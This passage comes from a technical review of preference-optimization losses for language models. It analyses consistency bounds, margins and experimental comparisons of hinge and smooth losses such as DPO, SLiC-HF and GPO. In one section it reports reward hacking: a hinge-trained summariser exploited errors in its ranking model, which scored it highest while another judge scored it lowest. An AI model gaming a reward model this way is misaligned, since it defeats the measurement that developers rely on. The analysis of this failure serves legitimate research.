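Mohri and Zhong then restrict the class. Suppose every model in H separates every two responses by at least γ (a required lead, unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter), and for each pair some models separate them by exactly γ in either direction. For a convex loss f that never increases, they prove the bound with

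Γ(t) = t / ( f(−γ) − f(γ) )

The factor comes from comparing the expected losses of a correct and a wrong ranking on a pair where a share p > ½ prefers y₁. A model that ranks the pair correctly with a lead of exactly γ has an expected loss of p f(γ) + (1 − p) f(−γ). A model that ranks it wrongly has z ≤ −γ, so its expected loss is at least p f(−γ) + (1 − p) f(γ). The wrong ranking therefore adds at least (2p − 1)(f(−γ) − f(γ)) to the loss, where 2p − 1 is the accuracy lost on this pair.

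For the hinge, the factor is 1/(2γ) for γ ≤ 1 and 1/(1 + γ) for γ > 1, so it is 5 at γ = 0.1, ½ at γ = 1 and ¼ at γ = 3. For the logistic loss, it is 1/γ, with γ measured in units of the scaled gap. The factor of 5 is worse than the factor of 1 for unrestricted functions because the theorem covers classes that cannot reach a lead above γ. If the class can also reach z = 1, the same calculation gives a hinge factor of 1/(1 + γ) for every γ.

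Almost no neural networks belong to such a class. As Mohri and Zhong point out, if a model's output varies continuously over a connected set of prompts, the model cannot prefer y₁ for one prompt and y₂ for another without scoring them equally for some other prompt. That leaves models with the same preferences for all prompts and models whose output changes discontinuously, such as decision trees. The scores would also have to cover a wide range, since with 1,000 possible responses to a prompt, the highest and lowest would differ by at least 999γ.

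Their practical proposal therefore moves the margin from the class to the loss, replacing f(z) with f(z − γ). A wrongly ordered pair has z ≤ 0, so its shifted loss is at least f(−γ). Dividing by f(−γ) gives a quantity that is at least 1 on every error, and from this they derive

err(h) − err* + M_err ≤ (1/f(−γ)) ( loss_γ(h) − loss_γ* + M_γ ) + A_γ

where loss_γ is the average shifted loss and M_γ its minimizability gap. The margin approximation gap, A_γ, is the average of the lowest shifted losses reachable on each pair, divided by f(−γ), minus the average of the lowest errors reachable on each pair. It is positive when the models cannot reach the margin or when raters disagree.

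Most of these terms cancel. If we insert the definitions of M_err, M_γ and A_γ, what remains is

err(h) ≤ loss_γ(h) / f(−γ)

With γ = 0, this reduces to the fact that the share of wrongly ordered pairs cannot exceed the average hinge loss. A positive γ adds little for the hinge, because it only divides β by 1 + γ and rescales the loss, like the adjustable margin in DPO-Hinge. Shifting has no effect for the exponential loss, because Mohri and Zhong show that it multiplies the loss by e^γ, and the division cancels that factor.

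### Is a margin necessary?

Mohri and Zhong conclude that a margin is necessary for consistency, but their theorem proves only that bounds are empty for classes that meet its three conditions. This result depends heavily on how equicontinuity is defined.

Under the usual definition, a class of functions is equicontinuous at an input if, for every ε > 0, there is a region around that input in which no function in the class changes by more than ε. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) uses this definition to prove an earlier version of the negative theorem for neural networks that share a limit on how fast their output can change. That version assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily close together, as vectors can.

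*Mind the Gap* requires only that some pairs are nearly inseparable, and claims that language models satisfy this because they are continuous mappings. But a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length can receive only finitely many pairs. If for every ε there is a pair whose two scores differ by less than ε under every model in H, then some single pair must meet this condition for every ε. All models in H therefore give that pair's two responses exactly equal scores, which contradicts the condition that H can rank every pair in either order. So the theorem doesn't apply to such a model.

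It also doesn't apply to a class in which scores can grow without limit. If some model ranks a pair correctly by a small amount, multiplying its scores by 1,000 multiplies the lead by 1,000. Mohri and Zhong assume this scaling in their positive results, where they describe language models as having unbounded logits.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If there is a pair that no model in H can separate by more than 0.01, a bound for all distributions must still allow an error of 1 at an excess hinge loss of 0.01. When training changes the model only slightly, fine-tuning may well involve such pairs, for example two long answers that differ in a comma. But the data in the counterexample consists entirely of such pairs. If they make up 2% of the data, they can add at most 2 percentage points to the error.

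In the setting of *Mind the Gap*, the argument does not depend on how ties are counted, because we can replace the zero model with one that ranks the pair wrongly by less than ε. This model's excess hinge loss is below 2ε, and its error is 1 under any rule for ties. The rule does matter in a related theorem on ranking positive items above negative ones, where Mao and colleagues count a tie as half an error and the lower limit on Γ falls from 1 to ½.

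The abstract of *Mind the Gap* also overstates the result when it describes a surrogate loss that goes to zero while the ranking error stays high. A hinge loss of zero implies no ranking errors. In the proof, the failing model's hinge loss is 1, and only the difference between that loss and the best loss in the class approaches zero.

A guarantee for the hinge loss requires a class that can reach a sufficient lead on each pair. Suppose H can reach both z = K and z = −K on every pair, where 0 < K ≤ 1. On a pair with majority p, the lowest expected hinge loss is then at most 1 − (2p − 1)K, while a tie or a wrong order gives an expected loss of at least 1. The accuracy lost is therefore at most the excess hinge loss divided by K, apart from the minimizability gaps.

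Mao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for linear models whose weight vector has length at most W. They set aside pairs whose inputs are closer than a distance γ, with a fixed penalty for each, and obtain the factor 1/min(Wγ, 1) for the ordinary hinge. With W = 2 and γ = 0.1, the factor is 5. They prove the same for networks with one hidden layer, with a different constant in place of W. These results don't require models to keep a minimum lead or any change to the loss.

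*Mind the Gap* itself contains a guarantee that doesn't require a margin. If the data consist of finitely many pairs with unanimous, non-contradictory labels, and the model can rank all of them correctly and scale its scores freely, then driving the DPO loss to zero drives the ranking error to zero. With n equally frequent pairs, each misranked pair adds at least 0.693/n to the average loss, so an average loss below 0.693/n implies a perfect ranking.

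The negative theorem also applies to the shifted loss, because f(z − γ) is still continuous and never increases. The shifted bound holds in the counterexample only because A_γ is nearly 1 there. For the hinge with γ = 1 and a largest possible lead of 0.01, A_γ is 0.995.

### The margin-capacity profile

When the lead cannot exceed a capacity K, even the best model may fall short of the margin. Mohri and Zhong measure the consequence by the margin-capacity profile,

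f(K − γ) / f(−γ)

The profile is the right-hand side of the guarantee err(h) ≤ loss_γ(h)/f(−γ) for a model that has the largest possible lead, K, on every pair, when all labels are unanimous. This model makes no errors, so a lower value means a tighter bound. The comparison covers the logistic loss and the polynomial hinge losses max(0, 1 − z)^k, which include the plain hinge (k = 1), the squared hinge (k = 2, called the truncated quadratic loss above) and the cubic hinge (k = 3). The profile of a polynomial hinge loss is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k when γ > K. The table gives exact values for K = 1, with β = 1 for the logistic loss.

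| Loss | γ = 0 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Logistic | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

At γ = 2, the plain hinge has the worst value of the four. The higher powers, which are differentiable everywhere and have curvature at the reference policy, do better. For max(0, 1 − z)^k, the curvature ratio is k − 1, so the local expansion has a finite target for the squared and cubic hinges but not for the plain one. The cubic hinge's target is z = ½, halfway to z = 1, where the loss becomes flat.

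In Mohri and Zhong's formula, the profile rises towards 1 as γ grows at a fixed capacity, for every polynomial hinge. They describe it as decaying instead, in proportion to 1/γ³ for the cubic hinge. They also criticise bounded losses for having a profile that tends to 1, but polynomial hinges have the same property.

The ranking of the losses can also change when labels are not unanimous, because high powers penalise every dissenting vote heavily. With K = 1, γ = 2 and a 70% majority on each pair, the best guaranteed upper bound on the error is 0.87 for the plain hinge and 0.88 for the cubic hinge, while the true error is 0.30. With a 90% majority, the cubic hinge again has the better guarantee, at 0.50 against 0.73 for the plain hinge.

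For the logistic loss, they derive an approximate best margin of K + (1/β) log(ε/(βK)), where ε is the excess loss that remains after training. With K = 5, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.1, but the expression they minimise is lowest near 2.3. For the hinge, we can solve the same problem exactly when K is at least 1. The best guarantee is ε/K, reached at γ = K − 1, which puts the kink at the model's capacity. Both calculations hold ε fixed as the margin grows. Since a shifted hinge is a rescaled hinge multiplied by 1 + γ, this assumes that training reduces the rescaled loss further for larger margins. The apparent benefit of a larger margin comes from that assumption.

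### Experiments with higher powers and adaptive margins

To test the profile, Mohri and Zhong trained models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons with γ = 1. To limit the models' capacity, they used rank-8 LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. After 550 steps, the final ranking accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge.

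Neither the main text nor the appendix states whether this accuracy is for training pairs or held-out pairs. It is also unclear whether a pair counted as correct when its order was right or only when its lead passed the margin. People often disagree about such comparisons, so 99.7% agreement with held-out labels is hard to believe. The figure more likely describes how well each loss fitted its training data.

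The experiment did not include the plain hinge or the squared hinge, and IPO represented the quadratic losses. It therefore gives no direct evidence about a loss with a kink. The losses also differ in steepness. If all three had the same shift of 1, their initial slopes in z would have sizes of 12 for the cubic hinge, 4 for the squared loss and 0.73 for the logistic loss with β = 1. A loss may get further in a run of fixed length just because it is steeper, unless the optimiser evens out the scale of the gradients.

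The other experiments concern Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), which Mohri and Zhong designed so that similar responses need a smaller lead. Its loss is

−log σ( z − τD )

where D measures how different the two responses are, for example by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, and τ is a positive constant. This is the ODPO loss of Amini and colleagues with the offset based on difference in meaning instead of difference in quality, so it never stops pushing.

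The SA-DPO theorem covers a slightly different loss, in which each pair's term is divided by f(−τD). This would give near-synonyms more weight than the training loss does. The factor in the bound stays finite when some responses are almost identical, contrary to the SA-DPO paper's argument that it explodes and that a uniform margin therefore fails. As the margin goes to zero, the factor tends to 1/f(0), which is only 1.44 for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge.

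Mohri and Zhong first tested SA-DPO on 100 artificial pairs of nearly identical responses, using Llama-3-8B. DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and an average lead of about 1.7, while SA-DPO ended with a loss of 0.003 and a lead of about 6.3. SA-DPO therefore separated the synonyms far more than DPO did, contrary to Mohri and Zhong's interpretation that DPO forces a difference between synonyms and SA-DPO relaxes it. DPO has no margin to relax, and the shift in SA-DPO can only raise the target. With τ = 5 and an edit distance below 0.1, the shift is under 0.5, which raises the initial slope from 0.50 to at most 0.62. That hardly explains such a large difference, so the runs may have differed in some other setting.

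The experiments on realistic data are more informative. One fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, and measured ranking accuracy on test pairs. Another trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a smaller mixed dataset, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. SimPO had a fixed margin of 0.7, and τ was set so that SA-DPO's average margin matched it.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
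|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, more distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, more distinct half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are small except on the most similar fifth of pairs, where SA-DPO's loss is closest to DPO's. A larger margin on those pairs therefore cannot explain the 11-point difference, but the margins on other pairs may have helped through the shared weights. An automatic judge comparing written answers to 200 prompts preferred SA-DPO's to DPO's 58.5% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 65%.

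### From correct ranking to a good policy

A policy can rank every pair correctly and still write poor answers. If it spreads its probability almost evenly over 100 responses, the best one appears barely 1% of the time. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, therefore bound the distance between the trained policy π and a target policy π*. Their framework applies a loss to

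log[π(y_w)/μ(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/μ(y_l)]

where μ is a normalising policy. Choosing μ = π_ref gives the gap ρ, and a constant μ gives the log-ratio ℓ, as in SLiC-HF.

Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- Realizability: one policy π* in the class minimises the expected loss on every pair at once.
- Properness: the best value for a pair is a fixed function of the share of people who prefer y₁.
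- Curvature: the expected loss grows at least quadratically, with a constant c, as a policy's gaps move away from those of π*.
- Coverage: an error on the responses that π* writes is at most C times as large, on average, as the error on the responses in the data.

They also assume that log-probabilities are bounded, with R limiting the size of the gaps. If the policy's loss is within ε of the optimum and C is at least 1, then up to constant factors

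E[KL(π*, π)] ≤ √(Cε/c) + e^R Cε/c

The term e^R makes the bound very loose for long texts. The bound requires every log-probability to be at most R/4 in absolute value, so a response with a log-probability of −100 means that R is at least 400, and e^400 has 174 digits.

Agarwal and colleagues list the logistic, squared and squared hinge losses as proper. They do not list the plain hinge, which does not fit the definition because it has no single best value on an evenly split pair.

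The hinge has no curvature away from its kink, but when raters disagree, the kink can take the place of curvature. The curvature assumption applies to the expected loss around π*. On a pair with a 73% majority, the expected hinge loss is lowest at z = 1 and rises with a slope of at least 0.27 on each side. If z stays within ±10, this rise lies above a parabola with c of about 0.05.

Realizability fails once a prompt has three responses and every vote has a clear but not unanimous majority, because no set of scores gives all three pairs their best gaps. With unanimous and consistent labels, one policy can satisfy every pair, but the loss is flat beyond the margin and c is zero. Apart from special mixtures of the two cases, the theorem covers the hinge at most for prompts with two responses. In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues relax realizability but require curvature in the loss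 itself, which the hinge lacks.

When realizability holds, π* does not depend on how often each pair occurs, unlike the hinge minimiser in the three-response example. The frequencies still affect coverage. If π* produces a response half the time but that response appears only 1% of the time in the data, C may be as large as 50. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that limited coverage is one of the main obstacles to learning from stored pairs, and suggest choosing more carefully which responses to collect.

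The normalising policy μ does not appear in the bound, but it changes the target π*. With the logistic loss and Bradley-Terry preferences, π*(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)), taking β = 1. Suppose π_ref gives two responses probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the second has a reward higher by 1. The target gives the second response a probability of 13% if μ = π_ref and 73% if μ is constant. A good bound on the distance to π* is therefore useful only if developers want π*.

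To test the theory, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the logistic and squared losses with each choice of μ. They trained for 20,000 steps with a small KL penalty. A Gemini model, prompted to prefer very short, high-quality summaries, compared the resulting summaries with the initial policy's. Quality rose about equally fast under both losses, but it peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed under the logistic loss, while it stayed high under the squared loss. Normalising by π_ref was consistently better than a constant μ with the squared loss, but the choice made little difference with the logistic loss before the collapse.

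The log-probabilities of both responses fell under both losses, but much faster under the logistic loss. By the end, the average gap was about 73 for the logistic loss and just under 5 for the squared loss. The curvature at those gaps, measured in units of the scaled gap, was 0.0007 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the squared loss's stability to its curvature, which keeps c large and R small. But the squared loss also has a finite target, whereas the logistic loss keeps widening the gap on unanimous pairs, so either property could explain the stability. Training with a hinge loss would help separate the two explanations, because a hinge stops at a finite margin but has no curvature. Agarwal and colleagues include SLiC-HF's hinge in their framework but did not train a model with it.

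## How do hinge losses compare with smooth losses in experiments?

Several groups have trained language models with hinge losses, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Those models have long been superseded, so their absolute scores no longer matter much, but the experiments are still useful as evidence of whether the shape of the loss made a difference. Few of them isolate that effect, because the hinge and the smooth loss usually also differed in their use of the reference policy, in a likelihood term, or in how well the value of β suited each loss.

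### SLiC-HF and reinforcement learning

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries by the people who wrote them. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on pairs labelled by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. The ranking model was trained on 64,000 human comparisons and matched people's choices on 73% of held-out pairs.

The ranking model was also the automatic judge, which favours any method trained on its labels. It rated the model's summaries above the human-written ones 45% of the time before preference training and 86% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best of eight candidates, with no ranking loss, reached 65%. Human raters, shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, also favoured SLiC-HF. They chose its summary 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those of the other two models 5% each.

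To compare SLiC-HF with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues used existing summaries from a 6-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. Raters preferred SLiC-HF to PPO 66% of the time. When a model that scores each summary separately replaced the ranking model, they preferred SLiC-HF 56% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Before either model received preference training, the T5 model had already won 56% of comparisons with the 6-billion-parameter model, which was also not a significant difference. The SLiC-HF summaries were also longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two methods performed about equally once length was controlled for.

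SLiC-HF roughly matched PPO while using about a quarter as much memory for model weights during training. But the experiment did not test a smooth pairwise loss, so it cannot show whether the hinge shape helped.

### Hinge and logistic losses on the same pairs

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, made the direct comparison. They trained the same 770-million-parameter T5 model with the logistic loss of DPO, the GPO hinge, and a plain hinge on ℓ without π_ref. They combined each loss with three sources of pairs:

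- human comparisons of responses that other models had written
- samples from the starting model, labelled by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model
- samples chosen by rejection sampling, with labels from the same ranking model

Rejection sampling approximates drawing from the optimal KL-regularised policy. The starting model generates 64 candidates, and the algorithm samples from them until it has accepted eight. It accepts a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/0.5), where r is the candidate's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. A candidate whose reward is 1 below the highest therefore has a 14% chance of acceptance each time the algorithm considers it.

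The table gives the share of responses that a prompted PaLM 2 model preferred to the target text from the earlier fine-tuning data. The dialogue task used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset.

| Task and source of pairs | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge with π_ref | Hinge without π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, human comparisons | 67.7% | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| TL;DR, model's own samples | 69.0% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
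| TL;DR, rejection sampling | 71.9% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 24.0% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| Dialogue, model's own samples | 39.6% | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Dialogue, rejection sampling | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.6% |

The logistic loss beat the GPO hinge in every row, but only by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Removing π_ref from the hinge lowered performance by 1.1 to 7.2 points. In dialogue, replacing human comparisons with the model's own samples added 13 to 16 points under every loss, far more than any change of loss did.

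Little limited how far Liu and colleagues' plain hinge could separate the preferred and rejected responses. They dropped SLiC-HF's likelihood term because it had not significantly improved their results. They list this and how they paired the candidates as two small differences between SLiC-HF and their plain hinge on the model's own samples. The margin is a third, larger difference. SLiC-HF stopped pushing at ℓ = 1, while the plain hinge with β = 0.05, their default for all three losses, keeps pushing until ℓ = 20, where the preferred response is nearly 500 million times as likely as the rejected one.

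On TL;DR, the plain hinge received the highest scores from the ranking model and the lowest from PaLM 2, regardless of which pairs were used for training. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits errors in the reward model. They may have made the problem worse by selecting each run's checkpoint by the ranking model's score. A second reward model also rated the plain hinge highest on TL;DR, but it was trained on the same human comparisons and could have the same errors.

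Human ratings did not settle which loss is better. On TL;DR, raters scored responses from models trained with the logistic loss higher than those from models trained with the GPO hinge for each source of pairs, but by at most 0.06 on a five-point scale. In dialogue, they scored the hinge responses higher by 0.23 to 0.35, the opposite of PaLM 2's judgment. The raters compared responses from models trained with the same loss on different sources of pairs, and never saw responses from the two losses side by side.

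Liu and colleagues tried three values of β on TL;DR and found that 0.05 worked best. They do not report tuning β separately for every combination in the table, so a difference of a point or two could come from using the same β throughout. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, but only with the logistic loss.

### Separating the hinge from the reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared methods on larger models in *SimPO*, training two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The Base versions had received only ordinary fine-tuning on open data before they were trained on UltraFeedback. The Instruct versions started as the developers' released chat models and were then trained on pairs of their own responses, ranked by a separate reward model. Meng and colleagues report tuning every method thoroughly.

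On AlpacaEval 2, with 805 questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SLiC-HF scored 2.7 to 13.4 points below DPO in all four settings. The gap may not be due to the hinge alone, because SLiC-HF also lacks π_ref and has a likelihood term. Other rows of the same comparison help separate these differences. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent.

| Method | Shape | Lead measured by | Likelihood term | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama Base | Llama Instruct |
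|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | none | none | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | hinge | ℓ | yes | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | logistic | ℓ | yes | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| SimPO without per-token averaging | logistic | ℓ | no | 11.9 | 19.1 | not run | not run |
| RRHF | hinge | ℓ̄ | yes | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SimPO with zero margin | logistic | ℓ̄ | no | 16.8 | 30.9 | not run | not run |
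| SimPO | logistic | ℓ̄ | no | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| DPO | logistic | ρ | no | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | squared | ρ | no | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |

Contrastive Preference Optimization (not the CPO of Yang and colleagues) is the closest smooth counterpart of SLiC-HF. Both use raw log-probabilities and raise the likelihood of the preferred response, so their losses differ mainly in shape. Averaged over the four settings, SLiC-HF scores 18.6% and the smooth method 18.3%. On Arena-Hard, the averages are 14.6% and 16.0%, but the smooth method's responses were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. The smooth loss has no clear advantage on either benchmark.

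DPO's lead over SLiC-HF therefore probably comes mostly from the quantity each loss uses. Since ℓ uses total log-probabilities, it partly reflects the difference in length between the two responses. Subtracting ℓ_ref removes much of this effect, and averaging per token removes it more directly. A smooth loss on raw log-probabilities had the same difficulty as a hinge: without the averaging, SimPO's score fell by 9.6 points on Mistral Base and 13 on Mistral Instruct, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

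SimPO with a zero margin, which uses a smooth logistic loss, outperforms RRHF, which uses a hinge loss, by 5.2 and 5.6 points. RRHF's ranking term has no gradient once the preferred response has the higher average log-probability, whereas the logistic loss continues to widen the gap. But RRHF also has a likelihood term, so the difference in performance is not due to the shape of the loss alone.

The reference policy was not essential, since SimPO had the best score in every setting without it. SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model also stayed fairly small, which Meng and colleagues attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. None of these depends on the shape of the loss, so they might also keep a model trained with a hinge loss and no π_ref close to its starting point. The comparison does not include a GPO hinge, which measures the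 lead exactly as DPO does.

### Six losses and a range of β

Tang and colleagues trained models with the GPO hinge loss and the five other losses in their 2024 paper, varying β separately for each. All six losses used the gap ρ, and none had a likelihood term. Apart from β, the runs were meant to differ only in the shape of the loss.

Their first experiment used the summarisation data in an artificial setting. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, trained on the human comparisons, relabelled the dataset and later evaluated the results, so its judgments served as the ground truth throughout. The policies were T5X models. The appendix gives their size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another, but calls them "large" both times. The larger figure fits the usual size of that model.

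For every loss and every β, Tang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at two learning rates and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. They compared each checkpoint's summaries on 256 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained directly against the preference model. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could not detect small differences between losses.

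As the policies moved away from π_ref, their win rates rose and then fell. Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence and found similar curves for the six losses, with peaks at similar heights and divergences. The peaks occurred at different values of β, near 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly near 10 for the others. The paper gives inconsistent best values for the logistic loss, near 1 in one passage and near 10 in another.

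A second experiment used the original human labels. A prompted PaLM 2 model compared each policy's summaries with those of the starting model on 2,000 posts. All six losses reached similar peak win rates with β between 0.1 and 1, and their win rates dropped when β was larger. The policies trained with the six losses were also roughly equal in direct comparisons at β = 0.1. The best values of β were about a tenth of those in the first experiment, which used the same task, so a value tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

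These results agree with Liu and colleagues' findings on the GPO hinge and DPO. The hinge performed about as well as the smooth losses when the lead was measured the same way and β was chosen sensibly.

### Testing the curvature ratio against measured KL divergence

The same runs can be used to test the local expansion. If the curvature ratio measured how strongly a loss holds the policy to π_ref, losses with a higher ratio should have a lower KL divergence at the same β. Tang and colleagues recorded the median divergence during training. At small β the losses hardly differed, but at large β they separated into three groups.

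The table shows these groups alongside the curvature ratio and the scaled gap that minimises the full loss on a pair with a 90% majority.

| Loss | Curvature ratio | Best z, 90% majority | Measured KL at large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 0.80 | lowest |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 0.80 | lowest |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | middle |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.10 | highest |
| Logistic | 1/2 | 2.20 | highest |
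| Savage | 1/2 | 2.20 | highest |

The curvature ratio ranks two of the six losses incorrectly. It predicts that the policy will move furthest from π_ref under the hinge loss, but the policy stayed closer to π_ref under the hinge than under three smooth losses. It also predicts that the exponential loss will restrain the policy as strongly as the squared loss, but the exponential loss was among the losses that restrained it least.

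The expansion is not necessarily more accurate at large β, even though the policy stays near π_ref, because its accuracy depends on the scaled gap z and not on the gap alone. At β = 100, the hinge reaches its margin at a gap of only 0.01, and the logistic loss is already far from its parabola at a gap of 0.03.

At small β the expansion stays accurate for longer, but its quadratic term matters little. That term's slope relative to the linear term's is the curvature ratio times z. With β = 0.01 and a gap of 20, z is 0.2, so the quadratic term cancels at most a fifth of the linear term's push for any loss in the table. All six losses therefore push in nearly the same way, which may explain why their divergences were so similar.

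The behaviour of the losses far from zero predicts the order better. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that losses which stop raising the gap restrain the policy more. This correctly predicts that the hinge restrains the policy more than the logistic, exponential and Savage losses do. It does not explain why the hinge allowed more divergence than the truncated quadratic loss, since both become flat at z = 1.

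The minimisers in the third column may explain the measured order of the three groups. They reproduce that order with a 90% majority but would put the hinge last with a 60% majority, so this explanation requires mostly one-sided labels. Such labels are plausible here because a single model had relabelled the data. The step size may also explain the order. The hinge loss keeps its full slope up to the kink, so a step can easily carry a pair past a margin as small as 0.01, whereas the slope of the truncated quadratic loss shrinks as the pair approaches the margin.

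Neither account predicts the best values of β. If the curvature ratio determined them, the exponential loss would do best at the same β as the squared loss, and the logistic loss at twice that β. If the minimisers for a 90% majority determined them, the exponential and logistic losses would do best at 1.4 and 2.8 times the squared loss's β. The measured best values differed by a factor of about ten, although the win rates are too noisy to locate the peaks more than roughly.

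Tang and colleagues also measured how well the quadratic term tracks KL divergence on stored pairs, using the squared loss. Where the two rose together, ½E[ρ²] ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. For fresh samples close to π_ref, ½E[ρ²] should be about twice the divergence. On the stored pairs it was about a tenth of the divergence, so the penalty understated the policy's movement by a factor of roughly 20. The size of the quadratic term is therefore a poor guide to the KL divergence, even for the squared loss, which its expansion describes exactly.

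### Small models and mismatched settings

The most recent of these studies, by Yao and colleagues in 2025, used the smallest language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On the 805 AlpacaEval questions, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.9% | 16.4% |
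| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO-Hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| APO-hinge with softplus | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| Logistic loss cut off at zero | 31.1% | 13.9% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that hinge losses consistently beat their smooth counterparts. However, each score has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and DPO-Hinge leads DPO by only 0.2 points, or 1.4 after length correction. APO-hinge-zero leads APO by 2.0 points, or 1.4 after length correction. Because all methods answered the same questions, the differences may be less uncertain than if the scores were independent, but the paper doesn't report their uncertainty. After length correction, the best method scores only 0.7 points higher than the model did before preference training.

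The last row is Yao and colleagues' hybrid of hinge and logistic loss, which also has a flat region but has the lowest win rate of all. The softplus version also scored below APO-hinge-zero, which they take as a sign that the sharp cutoff matters. But they add that they had set β too high for the softplus version, so the two runs differ in more than the sharpness of the cutoff.

The paper attributes the hinge's better length-corrected scores to pairs in which the longer answer wins. Its explanation is that these pairs are easy and soon pass the margin, so later training concentrates on harder ones. This fits poorly with the paper's observation that most examples never reached the margin at β = 0.1. The paper does not measure which pairs reached the flat part of the loss and leaves this to future work. The experiments mostly used standard settings for existing methods and only slight tuning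 for the paper's own. The paper does not name the training data.

*Comparative Analysis of Preference-Informed Alignment Techniques for Language Model Alignment*, a student project at Stanford University, found the opposite. Koh trained Mistral-7B with several losses and had GPT-4 judge 128 samples per task. On summaries, SLiC won 23.9% of comparisons with the target texts, compared with 53.8% for DPO, 43.6% for IPO and 20.7% for the starting model. In dialogue, SLiC won 57.3% and DPO won 71.4%.

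With 128 samples, the standard error is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the difference on summaries, but the choice of β may. Koh set β to 0.1 for every method, but in the printed SLiC formula β is the margin. If the code followed the formula, the ranking term stopped contributing to the gradient once the preferred response was 1.1 times as likely as the rejected one. The training log is consistent with this, since SLiC barely learned to separate the two responses. In that case, the result shows the effect of a very small margin and is little evidence about hinge losses in general.

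### How well matched were the comparisons?

| Experiment | Largest model trained with a hinge | π_ref in the hinge | Likelihood term | β or margin tuned for each loss | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, 2023 | 11 billion | no | yes | no smooth pairwise loss | ranking model, people |
| Rejection sampling, 2023 | 770 million | with and without | no | one default for all | reward models, PaLM 2, people |
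| SimPO comparison, 2024 | 8 billion | no | yes | yes | GPT-4 models |
| GPO, 2024 | probably 700 million | yes | no | yes | preference model, PaLM 2 |
| Stanford project | 7 billion | no | yes | no | GPT-4 |
| APO-hinge-zero, 2025 | 0.5 billion | yes | no | very little | GPT-4 Turbo |

The GPO experiments are the best matched, because they measured the lead in the same way for every loss and varied β for each. They found no clear difference in quality, but they tested only small models on one summarisation task. The experiments with models of 7 billion parameters or more all used hinges without π_ref, so none of them compares the GPO hinge with smooth losses that also measure the lead from π_ref.

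These studies also include no comparison from 2025 or 2026 between a plain hinge and a smooth loss on a large model. Mohri and Zhong (2026) tested a cubic hinge but not a plain one. A matched test could use Hugging Face's TRL library, which already offers the GPO hinge as an option in its DPO trainer. Both losses could be tested with the same data and starting model, with a separate search over β for each.
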